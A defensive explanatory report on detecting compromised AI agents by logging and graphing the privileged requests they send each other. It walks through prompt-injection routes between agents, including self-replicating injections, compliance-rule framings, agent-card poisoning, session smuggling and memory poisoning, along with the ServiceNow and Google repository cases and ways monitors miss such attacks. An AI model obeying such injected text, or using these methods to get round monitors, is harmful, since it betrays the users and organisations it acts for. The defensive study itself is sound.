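# Detecting compromised AI agents by monitoring the privileged requests they send each other

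## Agents, delegation and elevated privileges

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Organisations increasingly run several agents together, each with its own job and permissions, and these agents pass work along by sending each other requests. An attacker who takes control of one agent can use it to ask a more powerful agent for something the first could not do alone. Each agent's behaviour looks normal, because the first routinely forwards requests and the second routinely fulfils them. Defenders therefore record which agent asks which other agent for what, learn which requests for powerful actions are normal, and investigate the rest.

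### Agents, tools and orchestrators

Definitions of an agent differ mostly in emphasis. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, stresses "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents in engineering terms, as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

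A developer gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which are software it can call, such as a database query or a function that sends an email. The model writes a call, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model stops making calls. All the model's input is text, whether it comes from the user, a tool or another agent. What the agent can do depends on its tools and the credentials they run under.

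Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code. Many such systems have an orchestrator, the agent or component that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. In Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator is a lead agent that sends each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and task boundaries. Early versions sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and some subagents misread the task or repeated each other's searches.

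Each of these assignments is a delegation, meaning one agent's request that another agent do something. The recipient may in turn ask a third agent for help, which forms a chain. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a delegation chain that ideally begins with a human granting permission. An agent can log in correctly and still take an action that doesn't follow from such a grant. An ordinary access log doesn't show whether it does, because it records only the login and the action.

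### Why operators split the work

Developers divide work among agents partly to improve performance. The agents can work in parallel, each with its own instructions and context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once). In 2025 Anthropic found that a lead agent with subagents outscored a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation, although its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat.

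Security is another reason to divide work among agents, because it makes it easier to apply the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. In an example from an O'Reilly article, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to settle a bill, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs authority over the bank account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly advises developers to define distinct roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", so that one agent takes in information and another acts on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this guidance with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

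Permissions tend to be broader than the task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Limiting permissions is harder for agents than for conventional software because a developer cannot list in advance every action an agent will need. Booth and colleagues pose this problem to the industry as an open question, along with how to handle authority that one party exercises on behalf of another.

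Splitting work between agents also introduces privileged requests, a new kind of event to worry about. In ordinary computer security, "elevated privileges" usually means administrator rights. Between agents, the term is better defined relative to the requester. An elevated privilege is permission to take a consequential action, where the requesting agent lacks that permission or few requests need it. A privileged request delegates a task that requires such a permission. The bookkeeping agent's message to the banking agent is a legitimate privileged request. Systems that divide privileges between agents depend on these requests to function, so a monitor cannot treat every one as an attack.

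### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model reads the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as parts of the same text, and it may follow either. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

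Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by marking which part of a query is a command and which part is data. David C argues that current language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token from all the text so far and don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Training and filtering can make injection less likely to work, but he doubts they will ever eliminate it.

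*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same failure in terms of trust. An agent should rank its sources of instruction with the developer first, then the operator and the user, and web pages, documents and tool results last. Most implementations in effect treat that last group as trustworthy. Other agents have no fixed place in the ranking. Chu describes trust in them as bound to their role, so an accounts agent will tend to accept what a ticketing agent reports about a ticket.

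That kind of trust can lead to a problem that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own system directory, so the operating system gave it a licence to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because its licence covered that directory.

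The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user did not. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the permissions of whoever invoked it, with no way to keep them apart. Such a compiler is a confused deputy, a component with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy also noted that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone later added the licence. An agent can likewise become a confused deputy when it gains a new permission, even if its instructions stay the same.

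Hardy's remedy was to have the compiler present a specific authority for each file it opened, an idea still used in modern authorization systems. David C thinks the language model itself can't be fixed this way and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The two positions are compatible because software outside the model can refuse an action regardless of what the model has been led to request, though only if someone has specified which actions to refuse.

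### What "compromised" covers

A compromised agent is one whose actions serve an attacker. Injected text can cause this, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from a software-security community, includes several other causes. An attacker may tamper with a tool the agent relies on, or poison the agent's stored memory, so that the effect appears long after the original contact. An attacker with leaked credentials can also use a separate program to send requests under the agent's identity, while the real agent may be running exactly as its developers intended. A monitor that sees only the requests may be unable to tell these cases apart.

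The term "compromised agent" excludes an agent that misbehaves with no attacker involved, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues list separately as a rogue agent. It also excludes a deputy that merely carries out a plausible request. This distinction matters because if a security team finds a harmful action in the deputy's log and shuts down only the deputy, the compromised agent keeps running. But if the request contains injected instructions and the deputy begins to follow them, both agents are compromised.

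### A constructed help desk

In a hypothetical example of these roles, a company that sells online software to other businesses runs a support desk where an orchestrator assigns the work and three agents carry it out. The desk's software lets any of the four send a request to any other.

| Agent in the constructed help desk | What it reads | What it may do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Ticket summaries and progress reports | Assign tasks to the other agents |
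| Intake | Tickets, which anyone may submit | Classify and answer tickets |
| Records | Requests from agents; the customer database | Read and change customer data |
| Accounts | Requests from agents; the list of user accounts | Reset passwords and grant roles, including administrator |

In a typical ticket at this constructed help desk, a customer asks why an invoice is wrong. The orchestrator gives the ticket to Intake, which asks Records for the customer's billing address and writes a reply. Most tickets need a similar lookup. Some customers are locked out and need Accounts to reset a password, and very few need a new role.

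Now suppose that hidden text in a ticket compromises Intake, which then tells Accounts that a verified customer has lost administrator access and needs it back. Accounts has the authority to grant the role, and Intake is entitled to send it requests, so Accounts grants the role and becomes the confused deputy.

If the same hidden text had led Intake to ask Records for another customer's address, the company would have suffered a leak, possibly a serious one. The request to Accounts matters more because an outsider with an administrator role can log in directly and act without further help from the agents, and closing the ticket does not remove the role. The request also connects the agent most exposed to strangers to the one with the most authority. David C endorses the rule that an agent that processes a party's text should hold no more privilege than that party does. Intake's own tools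 comply with this rule, but once Accounts acts on Intake's request, the stranger's text has reached the role-granting tool through a second agent.

Requests to the Records agent can also be privileged. One example is a request to replace a customer's email address, since the new address will receive whatever the company sends next, perhaps including a password reset link. Whether a request is privileged depends on the action requested, and the receiving agent's name is only a rough guide.

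The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar hypothetical scenario in which an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a system that sorts support tickets, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another of its scenarios, the attacker acts under a trusted agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate. Chu treats this as a general property of attacks on agents, which can cause harm through a combination of individually authorized actions.

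### Graphs, baselines and detection measures

If the harm lies in the combination, the record has to preserve how requests connect. A directed graph can do this, because it consists of nodes joined by edges that each have a direction. In a delegation graph, the nodes are agents and tools, and each request is an edge from the sender to the recipient. A path is a series of edges in which each begins where the last one ended, such as the constructed route from Intake to Accounts to the role-granting tool. An attack path must also be a time-ordered chain of causally linked requests and actions that leads from the attacker's input to the harm. Time order alone doesn't show that one request caused another. Even if Intake wrote to Accounts a minute before Accounts granted a role, Accounts may have granted it in response to a different request from the orchestrator.

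A monitor needs a baseline, a statistical description of past behaviour, to decide which edges to examine. For the hypothetical help desk, a baseline might cover how often Intake writes to Accounts and which actions it requests. Anomaly detection is the search for departures from the baseline. A detector typically scores each request by how unusual it is and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

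The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends behavioural baselines for monitoring agents, but warns that an attacker who impersonates a legitimate agent may evade tools tuned to normal behaviour until something clearly abnormal happens. Unusual requests can also be innocent. Anthropic observed that agents with identical starting points may take quite different valid routes to the same goal, so a baseline for agents has to allow for more natural variation than one for a fixed program.

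Five standard measures describe a detector's performance. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are malicious and that a detector raises 20 alerts, 8 of them correct. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of malicious requests caught, 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.53. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that set off an alert, 12 of 990, or about 1.2%. These four measures depend on the alert threshold the operator sets. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

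## How a compromised agent gets another agent to act

In the constructed help desk example, Intake's request to Accounts is one step in a longer process. The attacker's text first has to enter through an agent that reads it, then survive any rewriting as agents pass it along. It has to become a request that reaches an agent with more authority, and that agent has to carry it out. Researchers have demonstrated each of these stages and found several routes the request can take.

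### From hostile text to a privileged action

An attack can enter through any text that a stranger can write and an agent will read. Paul and Nandy (*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, 2026) tried 14 kinds of injection, with 50 versions of each, on a test system of six agents that analyse financial documents. Poisoned documents worked best, pushing the agent that retrieves them outside its permitted role in 48% of attempts. The four kinds that travel in messages between agents succeeded in 26% to 36% of attempts. Each figure is for the most vulnerable of three models, all from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks would work today.

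The agent that reads the hostile text often passes on only a summary, which may leave out the instruction. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), an early study of injection between agents, tested chains in which one agent read an email, PDF or web page and others, such as a summariser and an editor, reworked the result. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, an ordinary injection often failed to get past the second agent. Lee and Tiwari therefore added an instruction for each agent to copy the whole hostile text into its own output, so that the next agent would receive it too. In one attack, a document reader passed the text to an agent with access to a file of personal data. That agent added the data and passed everything to a coding agent, which sent the data to the attacker.

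A monitor can catch a copied instruction by searching for the same passage in successive messages, but a paraphrased one is harder to spot. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which an orchestrator directs one agent that queries a staff database and another that sends emails. They planted text in a public field of the database to get employees' social security numbers emailed to an attacker. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran all three agents, none of the attacks worked. When it remained the orchestrator but the more vulnerable GPT-4.1 mini ran the other two, an attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries on average. The database agent had paraphrased the hostile instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator had no direct sign of the threat. When GPT-4.1 mini was the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 ran the other two agents, the attack failed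 in four of six settings and needed at least 84 queries in the others.

The text has to give the agent a reason to ask for something before it can lead to a request. Naik and colleagues tried presenting the theft as a condition for continuing with the task, as a compliance rule and as a required output format. The most effective framing depended on the model. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the compliance rule succeeded once in 4 to 14 queries, and the condition for continuing succeeded once in 19 to 150.

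The receiving agent also needs the authority to comply. Sometimes it has that authority itself, as Accounts does in the constructed help desk. In the *OMNI-LEAK* system, by contrast, the database agent could see the private table only while a privileged employee was using the system. The attacker had no such access, so the planted text sat in the public table until a privileged employee asked an ordinary question that led the agent to retrieve it.

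### Five routes between agents

The table below shows five ways a request can reach a powerful agent in the constructed help desk. For these examples, the desk also has a directory of agents and a shared store of notes.

| Route | What happens in the constructed help desk | Who asks Accounts for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Direct delegation | Intake asks Accounts to restore a customer's administrator role | Intake |
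| Relay by the orchestrator | Intake reports that a ticket needs an administrator role, and the orchestrator gives the job to Accounts | The orchestrator |
| Automatic discovery | Intake asks for any agent that can grant a role, and the directory selects Accounts | Intake, through the directory |
| Reply | Accounts asks Intake about a ticket, and the answer includes an instruction to grant a role | Intake, but only in an answer |
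| Shared memory | Intake saves a note that a customer is owed the role, and Accounts reads it during a later ticket | Nobody |

A monitor that looked only for requests addressed from Intake to Accounts would catch direct delegation and could miss the rest.

The instructions Paul and Nandy injected produced requests outside the intended delegation path in 26% of attempts. A developer can block direct delegation by restricting which agents may write to which others, but this leaves open the route through the orchestrator, which usually has to be able to write to all of them.

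*OMNI-LEAK* used the orchestrator in this way. The database agent and the email agent have no information about each other. Once hijacked, the database agent returns the private data with an instruction to email it, and the orchestrator gives that job to the email agent. When the same model ran every agent, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the data once in 4 to 9 queries, GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56, and o4-mini almost never. Naik and colleagues point out that even one success in 500 queries could mean a leak within five days at a company of 100 people, if each person makes one query a day.

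They also ran the database agent without an orchestrator and changed the attacker's goal to copying private data into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when it worked alone, but with an orchestrator above it the attack succeeded once in 78 to 500 queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly harder to attack when it had an orchestrator. Tests of a single agent therefore poorly predict how the same model will behave in a group.

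An attacker who can talk to the supervising agent can get it to relay instructions to another agent without using hidden text. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes tests on a sample energy-management application built with Amazon's Bedrock service. Acting as ordinary users of the chatbot, the security researchers first got the supervising agent to describe its specialist agents in general terms. They then had it pass a message, unchanged, to the specialist for solar panels, which opened a fraudulent refund ticket. Amazon's protection against prompt attacks was off during these tests, and turning it on stopped all the attacks.

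Attackers can also exploit automatic discovery. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents that different organisations may run. Each agent publishes an "agent card" describing its abilities, and a host agent reads these cards to decide where to send a task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates that a malicious agent can put instructions in its card, which the host's model may treat as commands. The security company LevelBlue describes a card written to make the host choose one agent for every task and send it the user's sensitive data. In both cases, the host delegates work to the attacker. A compromised agent can also find a more powerful agent to help it through discovery, as happened at ServiceNow.

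After a host agent delegates a task to another agent, that agent can send instructions back. In October 2025 Unit 42 named one version of this "agent session smuggling". It works because two agents using A2A can hold a conversation about a task and remember its earlier turns. In the first test, a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for news about the AI market. Before answering, the research assistant asked several apparently harmless questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second test, extra messages from the research assistant led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for.

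An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the finished news summary. The victim delegated the original task to the attacker, the reverse of Intake's request to Accounts. Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

A compromised agent can pass an instruction to another agent through shared memory, without sending it a message. When Lee and Tiwari's agents shared a complete message history, hostile text could reach an agent even if the previous agent had not been deceived by it. Without the shared history, the success rate of their self-copying attack was about 20% lower.

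Stored text can also outlast the conversation that produced it. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of agents that each kept their own memories. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. GPT-4o gave the hostile text an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When the text also included an instruction to give it the highest rating, the average rose to 10, and the infection reached every agent in a town of ten in about five turns.

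An attack can combine these routes. *OMNI-LEAK* pairs a reply with a relay, and *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes scenarios in which an attacker enters through an agent's connection to a tool and then gains more privileges through A2A delegation.

### The ServiceNow attack

ServiceNow sells software for running companies' help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security products for such software, disclosed that a user with few privileges could get these agents to act on restricted records. Aaron Costello, who led the research, used the platform's discovery feature, which lets an agent that cannot finish a task get help from other agents.

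Discovery depends on three settings, and all three allow it by default, so an administrator can connect two agents without intending to. The language model has to support discovery, as both available models did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and Now Assist automatically groups agents that an administrator deploys to the same chat channel. Each agent also has to be marked "discoverable", and the platform does this when someone publishes the agent.

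Two ServiceNow components work in the background. The ReAct Engine manages the flow of information between agents and delegates tasks to them. When it needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one among the team's discoverable agents. In most other systems, the orchestrator also delegates the tasks.

For the test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read incident tickets to summarise and categorise them. The other could read, create and update records. He also set up an account that could submit tickets but not read other users' tickets, and used it to submit a ticket whose description contained instructions to copy text from a restricted ticket into the new one, with help from other agents if necessary.

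The instructions had no effect until the administrator set an agent to work on the new ticket. The categorising agent read them, and the platform brought in the more powerful agent to do what the categorising agent could not. The restricted text ended up in the new ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it because they owned the ticket.

The access rules still stopped the low-privileged user from opening the restricted ticket. But by default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, in this case the administrator, who was entitled to see both tickets. The author of the instructions was not entitled to see both, but the platform did not check the author's privileges. This is a version of Hardy's confused deputy in which the deputy gets its authority from whoever is using it. If the attacker had started the same interaction, the agents would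 have lacked the access they needed.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, more complex instructions led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and Costello could also email out the contents of records. The harm an attacker can do depends on the tools available to every agent on the team, so an attacker may find it useful to start with an agent that looks harmless.

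ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. Costello likewise described it to The Hacker News as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Customers can change those options, for example by requiring a person to approve powerful actions. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* covers the same findings and a separate flaw AppOmni discovered, which let outsiders impersonate legitimate users. ServiceNow began fixing that flaw in October 2025.

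Legitimate tasks also use discovery, so a monitor would have to detect when a request to categorise one ticket led an agent to read another ticket and copy its contents. AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents then used.

### One agent triggers another in a Google repository

ServiceNow's defaults put both agents on one team. In a case from August 2026, developers had put a barrier between two agents, but the weaker one could still get past it. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, examined the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents.

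Anyone could propose a change, and a triage agent would read the proposal, label it and comment on it. A second, more privileged agent would follow instructions in a comment that began with its name, but only if the commenter had a trusted role in the project. The triage agent posted from a user account with the trusted role of "collaborator", so if an attacker made it write a comment addressed to the second agent, that comment would pass the check.

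Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the setup. The triage agent at first ignored the injected text because its instructions were to apply the project's contribution guidelines. He then presented the comment as a step the guidelines required, and the agent posted it. The comment triggered the second agent, which followed the instructions in it.

The second agent could run commands without restriction, so an attacker could have used it to steal the agent's access token. The token did not allow changes to the code, but its holder could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and submit approvals in the name of GitHub's automated account. In a staged example, Lisichkin used these permissions to make a malicious change look as if it had passed review.

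Google soon added another pair of agents with the same weakness to the repository. One analysed issues that anyone could open, and it could post the command that started the other, which wrote code. The code-writing agent's environment held credentials for Google's cloud service and for the trusted user account. Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether those credentials would have let an attacker change the main code directly.

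Google hardened the repository after the first report and removed the workflows described in the second. It declined to pay a reward for the first because a human maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious change. In response to the second, it said code had to pass another internal review before reaching the codebase. These checks limit the likely damage, but they would not have prevented one agent from starting the other.

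In this case the delegation was a comment on GitHub, a public website. A log of only the messages agents exchange inside their own software would not have included it, and GitHub's record would have shown a request for help from a trusted collaborator.

### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

Pillar Security, Lisichkin's employer, calls the Google case the first practical example of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The vulnerable configuration was live, but the successful handoff happened in Lisichkin's copy. Costello staged the ServiceNow attack with his own accounts and tickets, and Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling used in real attacks when it published its tests.

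Outsiders had already tried the first stage in Google's repository. Another researcher had made the triage agent post a harmless marker, which proved that injected text could control its comments. Lisichkin also sent Google a log of further attempts by other people. He does not report that any of them got the triage agent to start the second agent.

A 2026 campaign came close to an attack between agents. According to StepSecurity, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw scanned public repositories for exploitable automated workflows from 21 February to 2 March. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Datadog, a monitoring company whose repositories were among the targets, describes it as an AI agent designed to attack GitHub's automation and workflows that use language models.

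A summary on the developer news site daily.dev lists seven targets and reports that the bot ran its own code in five of them. The bot also tried to inject Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by altering a file that gives it instructions, but Claude detected the attempt immediately. There, an attacker's own agent targeted another agent from outside, whereas the ServiceNow and Google demonstrations turned an agent that the organisation already trusted against its own system.

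## Recording who delegates what to whom

Security teams often add agents one at a time and monitor each against its own baseline. In *Detecting Threats in Multi-Agent Orchestration Systems*, Yossi Ben Naim (2026), a product manager at the security vendor ARMO, argues that this leaves the requests between agents unmonitored. Ben Naim works through an invented attack in detail but offers no measurements.

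In that example, a customer of a financial company pastes an error log with hidden instructions into a support ticket. A triage agent summarises the ticket and asks a records agent for the customer's history and those of similar customers in the same area. The records agent retrieves 2,400 records and passes them, with an email address, to a third agent, which emails a summary to that address. The address belongs to a real partner and is on the company's list of approved recipients.

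Each agent used a permission it held to do its usual kind of work. A monitor on the records agent might notice the size of the retrieval, but operators often set the alert threshold high so that legitimate bulk jobs don't trigger it. The requests between the agents are easier to recognise as odd, because the triage agent had previously asked about only one customer at a time and the records agent didn't normally tell the third agent where to send its email.

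*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes how an orchestrator can divide a harmful task among several agents so that the harm is visible only in their combined logs. Monitoring each agent separately would miss it. Dividing the monitoring between teams can make this problem worse. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups, where a different team monitors each group on its own platform and nobody can notice a pattern that crosses the groups.

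Monitors on individual agents are still useful, for example when an agent starts using an unfamiliar tool, and Ben Naim recommends keeping them. But in the constructed help desk, Intake's monitor would show only that Intake read a ticket and sent a request, and Accounts' monitor would show only that Accounts granted a role when an agent asked. The company needs a record of the request itself to connect the ticket to the role.

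### The fields of a delegation event

The table below shows one entry in such a record. In this entry, the constructed help desk's compromised Intake agent asks Accounts to restore an administrator role.

| Field | Value in the constructed help-desk event |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | E3 |
| Sender | Intake |
| Receiver | Accounts |
| Requested action | Grant a role |
| Resource and scope | One named user account; administrator role, with no end date |
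| Credential used | Intake's, to send the request; Accounts' own, to grant the role |
| Originating user and input | An unverified member of the public; the text of ticket 5127 |
| Parent request | E2, in which the orchestrator asked Intake to answer ticket 5127 |
| Time | 10:03:05 |

The software that carries the request should fill in these fields, because a compromised agent may lie about them. For example, a monitor that copied the originating user from Intake's message would record a verified customer.

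Like Hardy's compiler, Accounts uses its own authority on someone else's behalf, so the event lists both Accounts' credential and the requester's. An ordinary access log would show only Accounts' credential.

The parent field links the events into a chain, which an investigator can follow back from the new role to Intake's request, the orchestrator's instruction and finally the ticket. The chain also shows how far the result was from the task, since the orchestrator asked for a reply to a ticket and the system produced a new administrator.

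The outcome of each request is also worth recording. *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from the Kube Agentic Networking project within Kubernetes (a widely used system for running software across many machines), adds a field for whether a policy check allowed or denied an action. In its example, an agent calls a tool to delete a customer's data, and a gateway refuses the call because the user has only a support role. The record keeps the refused call and links it to the agent's earlier step. A series of such refusals could be an early sign that an attacker is testing what an agent can obtain.

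Many logs lack some of these fields. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools capture an agent's own model and tool calls well. The tools record interactions between agents less consistently, and fewer record the permissions behind an action. If a log omits that information, an analyst can only infer it afterwards.

### Comparing permitted and actual interactions

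Together, these events form a delegation graph. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed building two such graphs. The static graph comes from the system's configuration and contains every interaction the design permits. The dynamic graph contains the interactions that took place during a particular run. An edge that appears only in the dynamic graph means an agent has done something the design doesn't allow.

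This check is only as good as the restrictions in the static graph. The constructed help desk lets any of its four agents write to any other, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 permitted edges between agents, and Intake's request to Accounts is one of them. He and colleagues warn that real systems often fail to enforce limits on which agents may use which tools. SentinelAgent therefore also judges what happens at three levels:

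- **Nodes:** whether each agent keeps to its role and each tool behaves as its description promises.
- **Edges:** whether a message contains hostile instructions, or changes a task without the authority to do so.
- **Paths:** whether a series of interactions matches a known attack pattern, even if each step looks harmless.

Judging nodes and edges separately helps because an agent that follows its instructions correctly can still receive or pass on a hostile message.

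SentinelAgent is a language-model agent that runs alongside the others. Before the system starts work, SentinelAgent reads the configuration and drafts a list of normal behaviours and possible attack paths, which security staff then correct. While the system runs, separate models check the nodes and the edges. He et al. chose not to treat every unexpected path as an attack because that would cause too many false alarms. If a path matches a known attack pattern, SentinelAgent checks its nodes and edges again by a stricter standard. If they pass, it refers the path to a person.

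The evidence for SentinelAgent is two case studies, one of which used an email assistant with three agents. An incoming email contained a link to a malicious website and an instruction to forward the email to another address. The agent that writes replies forwarded it. The email took the same route between agents as one that gets a legitimate automatic reply, so SentinelAgent had to rely on other signs, such as the unauthorised recipient.

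The other case study used Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system from Microsoft. A text file contained a claim that it could be read only by running it as a program. The orchestrator told another agent to run the file, and that agent uploaded a local file to an outside server. The text file also contained what appears to be a forged conversation in which the user approves the action. A monitor that inferred approvals from conversation text could have recorded an approval that the user never gave.

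SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both case studies, but He et al. devised those attacks themselves and report neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. They acknowledge that hostile text can mislead SentinelAgent too, and that analysing graphs of large or long-running systems may take a lot of computation.

### Pipelines, orchestrators and shared ledgers

How the agents are arranged determines what the graph can reveal. He et al. consider three arrangements. The simplest is a fixed cycle, in which each agent hands its work to the next in a set order. The static graph is then a ring, so any other edge is a clear anomaly. Small errors can still accumulate over many rounds, even if every request goes to the right agent.

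In a system with an orchestrator, the graph looks more like a star. The orchestrator chooses which agents to use for each task, so there is no single correct path to compare a run with. It also sends most of the privileged requests. If the constructed help desk sent everything through its orchestrator, Accounts would receive every request from the orchestrator, whether the request began with a company manager or with hidden text in a ticket. The monitor would need the parent and origin fields to tell the two apart.

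An orchestrator makes the events easier to collect. Ben Naim points out that it already handles every delegation in a structured form, although companies usually send its logs to developers rather than security staff. He and his colleagues suggest extra limits on what an orchestrator may do in some situations, because a compromised one could do great damage.

Some systems, such as Magentic-One, also have a shared ledger, a store of plans and results that the agents can read. An agent may act on a false entry several rounds after another agent wrote it, so the graph has to include reads and writes as well as requests. Each entry should have its own node, because with a single node for the whole ledger, every agent that writes to it would seem to have a path to every agent that reads from it.

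Other systems have no central orchestrator. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with different operators, where each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another. A single malicious agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail and extract up to 94% of the relevant earlier tasks from honest agents. Because no orchestrator could keep the record, Laws and colleagues designed a cryptographic protocol that produces a verified trace of every action. A separate auditor then analyses the trace to identify the responsible agent.

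### Three ways to represent time

Researchers who study attacks on ordinary computer networks have faced a similar problem with time. In one such attack, called lateral movement, an attacker who controls one computer uses it to reach others on the same network. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) describes three ways to turn a log of connections into a graph, and all three would work for delegations.

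A static graph in Larroche's sense combines everything from a period into one graph, which is simple to analyse but loses the order of events. (He and colleagues also use "static graph" for the permitted interactions.) For the constructed help desk, such a graph would show that Intake has written to Accounts and that Accounts has granted a role, but not which happened first.

The fixed-window method divides the period into equal intervals, such as hours, and builds a separate graph for each. This preserves the order of the intervals but not the order of events within one. It can also split an attack across two graphs, for example if Intake sends its request at 10:59 and Accounts grants the role at 11:01.

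Window length also affects how well a detector appears to perform. Suppose that Intake sends Accounts 40 requests in one working day, five in each of eight hours, and that one of them is malicious. If the monitor merges repeated requests within a window, a one-day window contains a single edge, which counts as malicious. One-hour windows produce eight edges, one of them malicious. Without merging, there are 40 edges, one of them malicious. The attack is the same in each case, but precision and the false positive rate are calculated over different sets of edges. Window length made a significant difference to the results of Euler and Argus, two detectors for computer networks, in their developers' own tests. Larroche uses these tests to illustrate how such choices make comparisons unfair.

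A continuous-time graph keeps the exact time of every event. This preserves the most information, but it takes more computing power, and the extra detail adds noise that can cause more false alarms. Operators who log exact times can choose a method later, because they can build either of the simpler graphs from those logs. If they store only a static graph, they can't recover the exact times.

### Where the events come from

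Most developers build agents with a framework, a software library that handles tasks such as passing messages. These frameworks already produce much of the data needed to record delegation. According to Ben Naim, LangGraph logs each move from one agent or tool to the next, CrewAI logs the assignment of tasks, and AutoGen logs which agent speaks next. A company that uses several frameworks would have to translate between their formats.

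OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, describes each operation as a "span" with a start time, an identifier and usually the identifier of the parent span that led to it. All spans from one overall task share a trace identifier. The start time and parent identifier supply the time and parent fields of a delegation event.

The other fields are harder to fill. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies what to record when one program invokes an agent. The standard fields include the invoked agent's name, its model and the conversation it belongs to. They don't include the credential or the name of the calling agent, which a monitor has to work out from the parent span. Recording the text of the messages is optional. A default record of the constructed attack could therefore show that something invoked Accounts during a conversation,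 but not what it asked for.

These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists revisions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including new conventions for tool protocols and a distinction between remote agents and those in the same program. Version 1.37 also renamed the field for the model's provider, and the Kubernetes proposal's worked example still uses the old name. Microsoft and Cisco have contributed further conventions for systems with several agents, according to *Azure AI Foundry* (paulshealy, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. It had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the software company TrueFoundry. A team that builds a detector on these field names will probably have to update it.

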